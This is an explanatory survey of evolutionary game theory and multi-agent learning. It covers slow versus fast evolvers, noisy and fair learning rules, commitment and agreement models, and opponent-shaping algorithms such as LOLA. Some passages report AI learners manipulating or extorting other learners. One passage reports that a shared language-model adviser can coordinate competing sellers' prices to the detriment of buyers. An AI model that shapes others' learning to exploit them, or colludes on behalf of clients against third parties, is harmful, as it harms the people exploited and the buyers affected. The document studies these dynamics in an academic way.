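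The Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) explains that each of two partner species multiplies best where it is selfish and its partner is generous. Most individuals will therefore come from places where their own species is selfish. When such individuals from both species meet, both start out selfish, which favours the species that evolves more slowly. In a book chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann compare slow evolution to having one's hands tied, which lets a species commit to threats. A species does not choose to evolve slowly in order to make a threat, but its partner still has to adapt to it.

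Learning algorithms can show the opposite effect. In *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024) had two algorithms play a game in which each gets 1 if they settle on its preferred option, 0.1 if they settle on the other's, and nothing if they disagree. An algorithm does better by insisting on its own option unless its opponent is more than about 91% likely to insist too. Starting from random play, the faster learner averaged 0.70 per round, while the slower one, which had the stronger theoretical regret guarantee, averaged 0.36. When the researchers raised the slower algorithm's learning rate to make up for the difference in speed, the two did about equally well.

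The winner can also change over time. Veller and colleagues model finite populations in which rare mutations eventually move the two sides from one agreement to another. In the long run, neither generation time nor mutation rate gives either side an advantage in this game, but the strength of selection does, often in the opposite direction from the short run. If k is small, the side under weaker selection does better. A population under weak selection is more likely to adopt a worse strategy by chance. This lowers its payoff by 1 if it has the smaller share and by 2 − k if it has the larger one. When k is small, it leaves the agreement that gives it the smaller share more readily, and the other side then adjusts. When k is close to 2, it leaves the agreement that gives it the larger share more readily, so weak selection becomes a disadvantage.

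Other details can reverse the result too. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, find that rewards for cooperation, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can switch the advantage between the slow side and the fast side. In Gokhale's *Mutualism and Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2013), the Red King effect may not appear when more than two individuals interact at once.

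### Selection on how closely agents follow payoffs

If the way an agent learns affects its payoff, selection can act on the way it learns. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) applies this idea to b, the number in the Fermi rule that sets how strongly payoffs matter. In the paper's main model, an agent compares its payoff with what its other action would have earned against the same opponent, rather than copying other agents, and switches with the Fermi probability. Agents with a low b are noisy learners, who often make the worse choice. The model then lets b evolve according to the average payoff agents earn at each value of b. Being more sensitive to payoffs does not directly lower an agent's payoff, so any advantage of noisy learning has to come from its effect on others.

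One of their games has the same structure as commit-or-yield. A committed agent gets 1.5 from a yielder, who gets 0.1. Two yielders get 1 each, and two committed agents get nothing. Suppose a noisy agent with b = 2 meets a sensitive one with b = 16. If the noisy agent is yielding, it has little to lose by committing, since its payoff falls only from 0.1 to 0, and it commits 45% of the times it reconsiders. The sensitive agent then also earns nothing, and when it reconsiders, it yields 83% of the time, which completes the reversal of roles. A noisy agent that is getting 1.5 has more to lose and gives up its position only 27% of the times it reconsiders. Over many rounds, the noisy agent averages 0.74 and the sensitive agent 0.63.

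Some sensitivity still helps, because two very noisy agents often end up in the wrong combination of actions. In this game b rises from zero and settles at about 5.58, where neither noisier nor more sensitive newcomers can spread. The agents then earn 0.63 each on average, slightly less than the 0.65 they would get by acting at random. They would earn 0.8 if they all had a very high b, so the evolved state is a case of lock-in.

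In most prisoner's dilemmas, b keeps rising. Agents become better at finding their individually best action, which is to defect, and the average payoff falls. Exceptions occur when defecting against a cooperator brings only a small gain. An agent that sometimes cooperates can then encourage its opponent to do the same, which makes some noise worthwhile.

The outcome is different in the stag hunt, where both players do best if both cooperate, but defecting is safer for a player who is unsure what the other will do. In one example, b first approaches 3.01 and then the population splits into very noisy agents, which choose almost at random, and sensitive agents, which reliably make the best reply. The split benefits the population because the noisy agents sometimes cooperate and the sensitive ones follow them. Couto and colleagues also tried four other learning rules. The results for particular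 games varied a lot, but for every rule they found some games in which evolution favoured a limited degree of sensitivity.

### When selfish learning loses

In Couto's main model, agents learn which action to take, so in a prisoner's dilemma better learning mostly means more defection. This can change if they learn strategies for a repeated game, where an agent's action can depend on what the other did before. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) models agents whose strategies give a probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. A selfish learner repeatedly tries a small change to its strategy and keeps it if its own payoff rises. In a game where a player cooperates by giving up 1 so that the other gets 2, two selfish learners that started with random strategies ended up cooperating in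 only about 6% of runs.

The alternative is a learner that aims for both efficiency and fairness. When the two players' payoffs are close, it tends to accept changes that raise their total. When the payoffs are far apart, it tends to accept changes that narrow the gap. Most pairs of one such learner and one selfish learner ended up cooperating, even when both started out always defecting. Their payoffs are equal at that starting point, so the fair learner sometimes tries cooperating to raise the total. This lowers its own payoff at first, but once it finds a strategy that cooperates mainly in return for cooperation, the selfish learner learns that it does better by cooperating.

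The fair learner needs both goals. An agent that pursued only the total payoff ended up cooperating unconditionally, and the selfish learner exploited it. An agent that pursued only equality usually ended up with equal but low payoffs. The fair learner changes its priorities as payoffs change, which avoids part of the problem that Wang and Wu found with fixed weightings.

Whether the fair learning rule spreads depends on when success is measured. If agents copy learning rules based on their payoffs after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning takes over. If payoffs are measured somewhat later, whichever rule is already common tends to win. After about 60 steps, the fair rule does better however common it is, so even a small group of fair learners can displace selfish ones. A firm that replaces an agent after a disappointing first week could therefore end up with worse agents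 than a firm that waits.

Selfish learning can survive in games where selfish learners already reach an efficient outcome. In a repeated commit-or-yield game, for example, one selfish learner may end up always committing and the other always yielding. If taking turns would not raise the pair's total payoff, fair learners earn no more on average than selfish ones, even though they divide the total more evenly. Two fair learners may also fail to reach the best outcome in a repeated stag hunt if neither can raise the total payoff by changing its strategy alone.

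McAvoy and colleagues showed that selfish learning is unstable against fair learning, but not that fair learning would withstand every other learning rule. The fair learner also has to know the other player's payoffs, so a rival that misstated its payoffs might mislead it, as the deceivers in Heller and Mohlin's model misled others about their preferences. Opponent shaping, in which an agent deliberately influences what another one learns, needs even more information about the opponent.

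### One adviser on both sides

In all the models so far, each agent has its own learning rule or its own user. But many people, including some who deal with each other, may take advice from the same AI system. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman et al., 2026) models a large population in which each member follows instructions from one of a few language models. Each language model's provider wants its clients to do well on average, so the providers play a meta-game through their clients.

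If every provider advises only one side, such as only buyers or only sellers, the possible outcomes of a single round are the same as if the clients had decided for themselves. A new outcome requires some provider to have clients on both sides of an interaction, because only such a provider bears the harm that one client's action does to another. This already happens in online advertising, where one bidding platform may act for several advertisers in the same auction.

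In one example of a prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 5. One provider advises 90% of the people on each side and another advises the remaining 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so they lose 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 on average. The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators, so they lose only 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 on average. Both groups lose less than the 4 they would lose if everyone defected, but the large provider's clients, whose cooperation makes this possible, lose more than the small provider's.

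Having more clients is not always a disadvantage for a provider. In a game that rewards whoever chooses the majority action, clients of the larger provider do better because they are usually in the majority. Shaki and colleagues also construct a game in which only a group of exactly four wins a prize, and a medium-sized provider with four clients in each game does best.

Cooperation between clients may harm people outside the game. If the clients are competing sellers and cooperating means keeping prices high, a shared adviser can coordinate their pricing, which Carissimo's independent designers did not do. Carissimo and colleagues point out that internet platforms increasingly supply pricing algorithms to the firms that sell on them, which creates a conflict of interest.

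Repeated interaction allows many more outcomes. Sufficiently patient providers can come close to sustaining any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the others could force it down to. However, providers can see only that some clients have departed from an agreement, not who advised those clients. Shaki and colleagues solve this by having each provider in turn make random test moves, which help the others work out who is responsible. The sustainable outcomes include both full cooperation and much less efficient arrangements, so the result does not predict which one the providers will reach.

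The model assumes that clients always follow the advice and never change provider. Both assumptions matter a great deal in the 90–10 example. A client of the large provider who ignored the advice and defected would lose 0.4 instead of 2.3, as would one who switched to the small provider. If clients copied those who did better, the large provider would shrink and have less reason to recommend cooperation. With 90% of the population as clients, recommending cooperation instead of defection reduces each client's loss by 1.7. With 50%, it would reduce the loss by only 0.5 if the other provider still recommended defection.

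## Simulated populations that imitate success

A stability proof shows whether a few newcomers can upset a population. Simulations can measure how long the population stays where it is when newcomers keep arriving and what happens after some of them succeed, neither of which the proof shows.

### How an equal split breaks down

Dawid and Dermietzel simulated Ellingsen's bargainers, whose equal split is stable in theory while fair agents are in the majority. Their population has 100 agents and twelve strategies. An agent either demands a fixed share of the pie, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, or is responsive. Agents pair off at random in every period. Unlike in the standard demand game, compatible demands divide the whole pie in proportion to their size. From time to time, agents copy strategies that have earned more since the last update. At each update, an agent also has a 1% chance of switching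 to a random strategy. Each combination of settings had 20 runs of 50,000 periods.

When the researchers left out the responsive strategy, nearly all agents soon demanded half and kept doing so. When they included it, the equal split repeatedly collapsed. In the typical run they describe in detail, all agents updated together every 50 periods and were more likely to copy those with higher payoffs.

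Until shortly before period 20,000, almost all agents were fair. Then mutation and drift made responsive agents common, with some help from a short-lived group that demanded only 0.2. Bargaining still ended in equal splits, so an observer who saw only the agreements would not have noticed the change.

Around period 23,000, mutation produced a few greedy agents who demanded everything, and they spread until both the fair and the responsive agents had disappeared. Nearly every meeting then failed, and the average payoff fell close to zero.

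The equal split took almost 10,000 periods to return. Until then, the population passed through mixtures in which some agents demanded more than half and others demanded exactly the rest. For example, if the demands are 0.7 and 0.3 and 40% of agents demand 0.7, both kinds earn 0.42, but a responsive agent would earn 0.54. So responsive agents came back, greedy agents followed, and agreement collapsed again. This cycle repeated until a population of fair agents happened to form, and the equal split then lasted for the rest of the run.

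### Copying the best of five or the best of a hundred

In most of Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations, each updating agent looks at k randomly chosen agents and copies the one with the highest average payoff. A larger k means stronger selection, which they interpret as agents being able to observe the payoffs of more agents.

When all agents updated every 50 periods, the average payoff was 0.297 with k = 5 and 0.46 with k = 100. Any agreement gives the two bargainers an average of 0.5, so about 41% of meetings must have failed with k = 5 and 8% with k = 100. The table shows the average distance of demands from one half under each updating schedule.

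| When agents update | k = 5 | k = 30 | k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All together, every 50 periods | 0.219 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| All together, every 5 periods | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.050 |
| Separately, every 50 periods on average | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.083 |
| Separately, every 5 periods on average | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.041 |

Under strong selection, when every agent copied the best one, the equal split broke down more often in the example shown but recovered much faster. Suppose all agents are greedy and two mutants who demand half appear at the same update. They have a 40% chance of meeting at least once in the next 50 periods. If they do, and no other mutants interfere, they are the only agents who have earned anything. With k = 100, the whole population copies them at the next update. With k = 5, only about one agent in ten has either of them in its sample.

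The first compatible mutants may not be fair. If one demands 0.6 and the other 0.3, everybody copies the demand for 0.6, and agreement fails again. But under strong selection the population gets past such mistakes quickly. It also spends little time in mixed states, where responsive agents do well and can slowly replace fair ones.

The third row of the table is the exception to this pattern. When agents updated separately and rarely, raising k from 5 to 30 slightly increased the deviation, though the difference was not statistically significant. One possible reason is luck. Just after an agent updates, its average payoff is based on very few meetings, so a greedy agent may look excellent after one encounter with a responsive opponent. An agent that samples 30 others is much more likely to see such a lucky agent than one that samples five.

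Luck also seems to explain why more frequent updating had opposite effects when all agents updated together. It helped with k = 5, because the population left bad states sooner, but did harm with k = 100, because every agent could end up copying one that had been lucky in five meetings.

Strong selection may not be good for populations in general. Dawid and Dermietzel point out that their agents mainly have a coordination problem. There are only twelve strategies, and mutation keeps supplying all of them, so the population loses little by settling quickly. Dawid and Dermietzel expect this might change with a much larger set of demands. Their game also has a good norm for the population to find, which the commit-or-yield game lacks.

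### Why smooth equations miss the collapse

Carpenter's earlier *Evolutionary Models of Bargaining* (2002) compared simulations with numerical solutions of a standard learning equation. The simulations usually reached the same equilibrium as the equation, but the exact shares of the strategies often differed. Dawid and Dermietzel describe Carpenter's setup as having 1,000 agents and no mutation, with each strategy's next share proportional to its average payoff. With Ellingsen's strategies, the population reached the equal split if enough agents were fair at the start.

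Carpenter's setup left out the causes of the repeated collapses, so this result does not contradict them. Under replicator dynamics, when fair and responsive agents earn the same, their shares never change, and a greedy strategy that has died out cannot return. In a population of 100, chance alone can change the shares. If everyone copies a random agent at each update, a half-and-half mixture of two equally successful strategies lasts about 139 updates on average before one disappears. With 1,000 agents, it lasts ten times as long. Responsive agents can therefore gain a majority by drift much sooner in a small population than in a large one.

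Mathematical results show when the smooth equations predict a finite population's behaviour well. Benaïm and Weibull, in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, bound how long a large but finite population is likely to stay near an attractor, a state or set of states to which the smooth dynamics return after a small disturbance. Ellingsen's equal split is less secure, because nothing restores the majority of fair players once drift has reduced it. Dawid (2007), in *Evolutionary game dynamics and the analysis of agent-based imitation models*, shows that the equations' predictive power depends on their basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which a population reaches each outcome. A proof that a state is locally stable does not identify these basins.

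Simulations can therefore show how often a stable-looking norm fails and how much agents lose when it does, but the results apply only to the updating procedure used. In the table, the average deviation varies more than sixfold even though the game, strategies and mutation rate stay the same. Results also depend on who copies whom. Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with neighbors*, found that replicator dynamics among strangers only sometimes led to fair division, whereas agents on a grid who imitated their neighbours almost always reached it, and quickly.

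### Agreements with a penalty for breaking them

The bargainers so far bind themselves without asking anyone. The Anh Han and various co-authors have studied populations in which a commitment needs the other side's consent. In the earliest of the models discussed here, Han, Pereira and Santos (2012), in *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, let agents propose an agreement before they play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. There are four strategies:

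- Proposers pay a cost ε to offer an agreement to cooperate. If the other agent refuses, they do not play with it, and they lose the cost.
- Plain cooperators never propose, but they accept every proposal and always cooperate.
- Refusers reject proposals and always defect.
- Fake committers accept proposals and then defect. They must pay compensation δ to a proposer they have cheated.

In the main example, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. The arrangement cost is 0.05 and the compensation is 4. When two proposers meet, only one pays the arrangement cost. The table gives the average payoff to the agent on the left.

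| Own strategy | Against a proposer | Against a plain cooperator | Against a refuser | Against a fake committer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer | 0.975 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 2.95 |
| Plain cooperator | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Refuser | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Agents copy each other by the Fermi rule, and rare mutations introduce other strategies. A population of 100 consists entirely of proposers 77% of the time, refusers 19%, plain cooperators 2% and fake committers 2%. Proposers lose ground mainly because plain cooperators avoid the arrangement cost and can slowly replace them. Either kind of defector can then take over, and proposers have to spread through the population again.

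A single proposer among refusers does slightly worse than they do, and proposers come out ahead only when they make up about 5% of the population. A small group has to get that far by luck. For finite populations under weak selection, there is a simple test of whether luck is likely enough: the newcomers' strategy should earn more than the incumbents' when newcomers are a third of the population. Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation. A third of the proposers' meetings are then worth R − ε/2, and the rest are worth −ε, so their average beats the refusers' zero if

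ε < 2R/5.

Proposers must also do better than fake committers. If T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator and S is what that cooperator gets, the same comparison gives

δ > (T − R − 2S)/3 + 5ε/6.

A further condition ensures that proposers are likelier to replace fake committers than the reverse:

δ > (T − R − S)/2 + 3ε/4.

In the example, the cost has to be below 0.4 and the compensation above about 1.04. Han and colleagues also simulated higher mutation rates, and proposers remained the most common kind at all rates up to one in ten.

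Models of costly punishment have had less success in explaining cooperation, because punishers give up some of their own payoff to hurt defectors and get nothing back. In this model, the victim receives compensation that the offender agreed to in advance. With δ = 4, a cheated proposer gets 2.95, three times what it gets from an honest partner. This compensation makes fake committers disappear quickly, but it would also give real agents a reason to look for partners who are likely to break their word, which the proposers in this model cannot do. The model assumes that offenders pay and does not specify whether a court, a deposit or the loss of a reputation makes them do so.

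### Two firms and two technologies

In the prisoner's dilemma, it is obvious what the players should agree on. Ogbo and colleagues chose a game in which each side would prefer a different agreement. Two firms in the same market choose between a high-benefit and a low-benefit technology. Either costs 1. The high one brings in 6 and the low one 2, but firms that choose the same technology each receive only a fraction α of its benefit. With α = 0.5, the profits of the firm on the left are:

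| Own technology | Rival chooses high | Rival chooses low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 2 | 5 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

The high technology is better whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it and earn 4 between them. They would earn 6 if one adopted the high technology and the other the low, but the firm with the low technology would get only 1. An agreement therefore has to include a payment to that firm. If arranging the deal costs the proposer 1, a proposer that takes the high technology can pay its partner 1.5, and each firm ends up with 2.5.

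The model has the same four roles as before, except that acceptors who do not propose may prefer either technology. Proposers, refusers and fake committers also come in a high and a low version. Fake committers agree to one technology and adopt the other. For deals that leave both firms with equal profits, proposers have the advantage over all the others if

ε < b + c − 2 max(a, d) and δ > (3ε − b − c + 2 max(a, d))/4.

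Here b and c are the profits from the high and low technologies when the firms differ, while a and d are each firm's profits when both choose high or both choose low. The condition on ε means the agreement must add more to the firms' joint profit than it costs to arrange. In the example, ε must be below 6 − 4 = 2. If ε is 1, the penalty only needs to exceed 0.25, much less than in the prisoner's dilemma. A firm that breaks its promise and also adopts the high technology earns 2 before any penalty, compared with 2.5 if it keeps the promise.

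Agreements spread more easily in more competitive markets, where firms lose more by choosing the same technology. Proposers have the advantage when α is below 0.658 for an arrangement cost of 0.1, below 0.583 for a cost of 1 and below 0.5 for a cost of 2. These thresholds closely match the simulations, whether selection is weak or strong. At α = 0.7, two firms with the high technology earn 6.4 together, more than they would by choosing different technologies. The option of making agreements lowers the average profit at this α in simulations with weak selection.

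With more than two firms, the main difficulty is sharing the cost of arranging an agreement. Ogbo and colleagues give an example with five firms in which only two can use the high technology without crowding each other. Firms that propose agreements have the advantage over high-technology firms that refuse them as long as the arrangement costs less than 12. The limit drops to 1.05 against high-technology firms that accept agreements but never propose them, because a lone proposer pays for everyone.

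All these profits go to the firms. The model leaves out buyers, who may have less choice and pay higher prices when rivals agree not to sell the same thing.

### Why demands and agreements have opposite effects

A committed demand and an agreement both work by giving up options, but they behave very differently as they spread. The next table compares a committed agent with a yielder in the commit-or-yield game, and a proposer with a refuser in Han's prisoner's dilemma.

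| Share already using the strategy | Gain from committing instead of yielding | Gain from proposing instead of refusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | +1.97 | −0.04 |
| 10% | +1.70 | +0.05 |
| 90% | −0.70 | +0.87 |

A committed agent profits only from partners who give way, whereas a proposer profits from partners who cooperate. Since other proposers reliably cooperate, proposing becomes more attractive as it spreads, and the population's average payoff rises with it. Demands start to spread as soon as one agent makes them, but agreements need some luck or help before they benefit anyone.

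Consent matters because an agent that refuses a proposal keeps whatever it would have had without a deal, so the proposer can't take anything from it by threat. If an agent refuses a committed demand, however, both sides get nothing.

However, these models also assume away much of the bargaining. Agents who accept agreements accept any proposed terms, and when two proposers meet, one accepts the other's deal. Suppose that some proposers in the technology example pay compensation of 1.5 and others pay only 1. Two proposers of the same kind average 2.5 each. When the two kinds meet, and each is equally likely to propose, the stingy one averages 2.75 and the generous one 2.25. Copying would thus favour stingier terms. The total payoff stays the same as long as everybody signs, but an agent could protect itself by refusing to sign below a minimum. That would be a committed demand, and two agents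 with incompatible minimums would again fail to reach a deal.

### Who pays, and when

Han's calculations assume that mutations are so rare that the population usually settles on a single strategy before the next mutation occurs, so they leave out lasting mixtures of strategies. In *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues allow for such mixtures. They introduce each new strategy as 1% of a population of 1,000 and follow what happens, including cases where old and new strategies end up coexisting.

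In one-off games, proposers end up coexisting with acceptors, who cooperate under an agreement but defect without one, and never pay to arrange one. If cooperation is worth 1 to each player and an agreement costs 0.25, acceptors make up a quarter of the mixture when proposers pay before knowing whether the other side will accept, and about 14% when proposers pay only after the other side has accepted.

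Removing acceptors from the model increases cooperation slightly when payment comes after acceptance, as one would expect if they were simply free-riders. When payment comes first, removing them lets defectors take over. This may be because, with the payoffs used here, proposers who pay in advance do better than refusers only if proposers and acceptors together exceed a quarter of the population. Ten proposers among 1,000 refusers are far below that threshold. But acceptors earn the same as refusers when nobody proposes anything, so they can become more common by random drift, which makes it possible for proposers to spread. Responsive bargainers help greedy ones spread in a similar way.

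This also explains why proposers in Han and colleagues' study did not need such help. Their cost was lower and their population smaller, so five agents were enough. Population size and the timing of payment can matter as much as the size of the penalty.

In repeated games, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues find no lasting mixtures of strategies. The arrangement cost matters less there because proposers incur it once and benefit over many rounds. Acceptors mostly make it harder for proposers to establish themselves. If agents can apologise for breaking an agreement and the penalty for apologising is too small, acceptors take over by defecting and apologising every time.

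Proposers can limit free-riding by insisting that the other side share the cost of arranging the agreement. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, found that this produces substantially more cooperation. An outside institution can also organise the agreement. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, return to the technology game and give such an institution a fixed budget per firm. At every budget they tried, rewarding firms that kept agreements produced more coordination than spending the same amount on penalties for firms that broke them. With the payoffs above, moving money from rewards for keeping agreements to rewards for joining them steadily reduced coordination. They measured how often firms coordinate, without deducting the cost of the rewards.

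Getting more agents to accept agreements may achieve little if they can leave afterwards. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) models players who can leave the game for a safe payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. With this option, more players accepted agreements, but many then left, and cooperation fell to almost nothing once agreements had even a small cost.

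Song and Han then added rewards. When only players who signed and cooperated were eligible, a reward of about 0.75 moved the population from defection to cooperation. When everyone who signed and did not defect was eligible, some players signed, left and collected the reward. Rewarding this wider group reduced cooperation, but could still raise the population's total payoff when leaving had a high payoff and the budget for rewards was small.

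## Reinforcement learning agents that influence each other's learning

In the simulated populations, successful strategies spread from one agent to another, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns from its own rewards. If an opponent behaves the same way for long enough, the agent learns the best reply to that behaviour. A patient opponent can therefore choose its behaviour so that the agent learns a reply that benefits the opponent.

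Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments*, demonstrate this with two firms that choose quantities x and y of the same product. The price is 50 − (x + y), and each unit costs 1 to make. A firm that takes its rival's quantity y as given earns most by producing (49 − y)/2. If both firms learn this way, each ends up producing 16.3 and earning 267. If one firm instead holds its quantity at 24.5, its rival learns to produce only 12.25, and the first firm earns 300 while the rival earns 150. But if both firms hold their quantities at 24.5, the price falls to 1 and neither makes any profit.

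### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Holding firm on a single action achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, since the best reply to constant defection is to defect. An agent can instead hold firm on a rule for responding to the other player. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered some surprisingly powerful rules of this kind in 2012. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, a player who looks only at the previous round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson named these rules zero-determinant strategies, after a step in their proof. Extortion is the case in which

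own payoff − P = χ × (other player's payoff − P).

Here P is the payoff from mutual defection, and the extortion factor χ is greater than 1. With χ = 3, the extorter gains three units over mutual defection for every unit the other player gains. If χ is 1, both players earn the same, and the rule can be tit-for-tat, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* points out.

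Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator −1. The following rule then enforces χ = 3.

| Previous round | Extorter's probability of cooperating |
| --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0.3 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against this rule, the other player's average payoff is 3/7 times the share of rounds in which it cooperates. It earns nothing by always defecting, 0.21 by cooperating half the time and 0.43 by always cooperating. A learner that follows its reward will therefore end up always cooperating. The extorter then earns 1.29, more than it would get from mutual cooperation. People can respond in a similar way. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that in long games against people who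 knew they were playing a computer, the computer earned more by extortion than by generosity.

Extortion works only if the other player adapts. When two of these extorters meet, each payoff has to be three times the other, which is possible only if both are zero. Tit-for-tat forces the two payoffs to be equal, so an extorter gets nothing from it either. If the extorter learns and the other player doesn't, the extorter has a reason to become fairer. *Outlearning extortioners* studies "unbending" strategies that can promote fairness in this way.

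Copying also limits extortion. In a hypothetical population of extorters and learners, the learners cooperate with each other and give in to extorters. Extorters earn 1.29 from learners and nothing from other extorters, while learners earn 1 from each other and 0.43 from extorters. This is the commit-or-yield game with different payoffs. Extortion spreads by copying until two fifths of the population use it, and everyone then earns 0.77 instead of the 1 they would earn if all were learners. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* similarly describes extortion as powerful for an individual but unstable in a population.

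### The first opponent-shaping algorithms

Press and Dyson worked out their rules by hand, whereas opponent-shaping algorithms are designed to learn how to influence another learner. An early and influential example is LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

An ordinary, or "naive", learner adjusts its parameters in the direction that would most increase its payoff if the other agent stood still. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take a naive learning step, and considers how its own parameters affect that step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' parameters, V₁ and V₂ their payoffs, and α the size of the step. The first agent then adjusts θ₁ to increase

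V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + α ∂V₂/∂θ₂).

The predicted step depends on θ₁ because what the second agent learns depends on how the first agent behaves. LOLA needs the second agent's parameters and payoffs to make this prediction.

Christopher Lu and colleagues published an alternative, M-FOS, in 2022. It treats many rounds of the opponent's learning as one long game and learns by trial and error how to play it, so it does not have to calculate the opponent's next step. Later methods have surpassed both algorithms, but LOLA's successes and failures still show what can happen when two agents try to lead each other.

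### Two leaders on one bicycle

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents mostly learn to play tit-for-tat, while naive learners mostly defect. But Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, found a game in which LOLA makes both agents worse off. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing in opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y. The bicycle moves properly only if the forces roughly cancel out, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. The riders try to minimise their losses, which are

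(x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y.

Naive learners stop adjusting when x + y = 1, where their average loss is zero. (The lowest possible average is −1/4, at x + y = 1/2.) A LOLA rider expects that if it pedals harder, the other will ease off. Adding this expected response to the first rider's loss gives

(x + y)² − 2x − 4α(x + y)(x + y − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the point at which LOLA riders stop:

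x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α).

With α = 0.1, the sum is 4/3 and the average loss is 4/9, which matches the simulations by Letcher and colleagues. With α = 0.2, the sum is 3 and the average loss is 6. As α approaches 0.25, the loss grows without limit.

To show that both riders lose, Letcher and colleagues compare stopping points with the same x for the first rider, and stopping points with the same y for the second. These are separate comparisons, since x and y cannot both stay the same when their sum changes. The conclusion is still correct. When both riders use the same algorithm and step size, x and y always change by equal amounts, so the difference between them stays constant. With α = 0.1, each rider's final loss is therefore higher under LOLA than under naive learning by exactly 4/9, from any starting point.

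Each LOLA rider wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner who will give way, behaviour that Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant". *COLA* (2022) reports that earlier work suspected this false assumption makes LOLA agents move away from good stopping points.

Letcher and colleagues propose a modified algorithm, SOS, which puts less weight on influencing the other agent when the agents are close to a stopping point. SOS brings the average loss in the tandem game back to zero and still learns tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

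Users might not choose SOS, though. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, finds that a LOLA rider exploits an SOS rider. The choice of algorithm is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, because each user does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses, but both would be better off if both chose SOS. Pairing a LOLA rider with a naive learner shows how the exploitation works. With α = 0.1, the LOLA rider eventually pedals 0.025 harder at every step, while the naive rider eases off by the same amount, and this continues indefinitely. If users copied whichever algorithm earned more, LOLA would spread and average losses would rise.

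### How extorters come to cooperate

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why similar pressure leads to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using the same payoffs as the extortion example. Its "learning-aware" agents play a long series of games against the same opponent, see how the opponent changes, and try to maximise their total payoff over the series.

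A learning-aware agent learns to extort a naive one, even if it starts out always defecting. When two agents that have learned extortion then train against each other, both become cooperative. The numerical example suggests that this happens because an agent's payoff rises with its own rate of cooperation as long as the other agent uses the extortion rule. Two extorters that never change stay at a payoff of zero. If they keep learning, each has a reason to cooperate more, which can raise both payoffs above zero.

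Learning-aware agents have to learn extortion first, however, and they need naive learners to do so. They ended up cooperating with each other in groups that included naive learners, but kept defecting in groups that did not. Meulemans and colleagues attribute the defection to the agents no longer seeing anyone else learn, so they cannot discover that tit-for-tat would make others more cooperative. In mixed groups, an agent can gain by starting to influence the naive learners, so mutual defection is not an equilibrium and the group does not get locked into it.

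This analysis also explains LOLA's mixed results. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the other agent's current parameters. If it looks only a few learning steps ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the real opponent, which is also applying pressure, and two LOLA agents learn to cooperate. If it looks 20 steps ahead, it prepares for an opponent that has already given in. Two such agents try to extort each other and both earn little. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that these agents were not simply defecting by training a new naive learner against one of them. The learner gave in to the extortion.

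They also tested a more complicated game in which two agents collect apples. The apples grow faster when a nearby river is clean, but cleaning it takes time, and the agents can temporarily freeze each other. Learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning. Even so, the naive partners earned more than they did alongside agents trained with earlier methods, because there was less freezing and pollution.

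### Adapting within a game

Meulemans and colleagues still had to designate some agents as naive learners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same agent can fill both roles. The agents are small neural networks that keep track of the whole game so far. They can adapt to an opponent during a game while their parameters stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Their parameters change more slowly, between batches of games.

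Weis's team first tested the mechanism in stages, in 100-round games with the same payoffs as before. They trained an agent only against randomly generated programs, each with fixed probabilities of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round. Because the agent could face any of these programs, it learned to work out during the game what kind of opponent it had and make the best reply.

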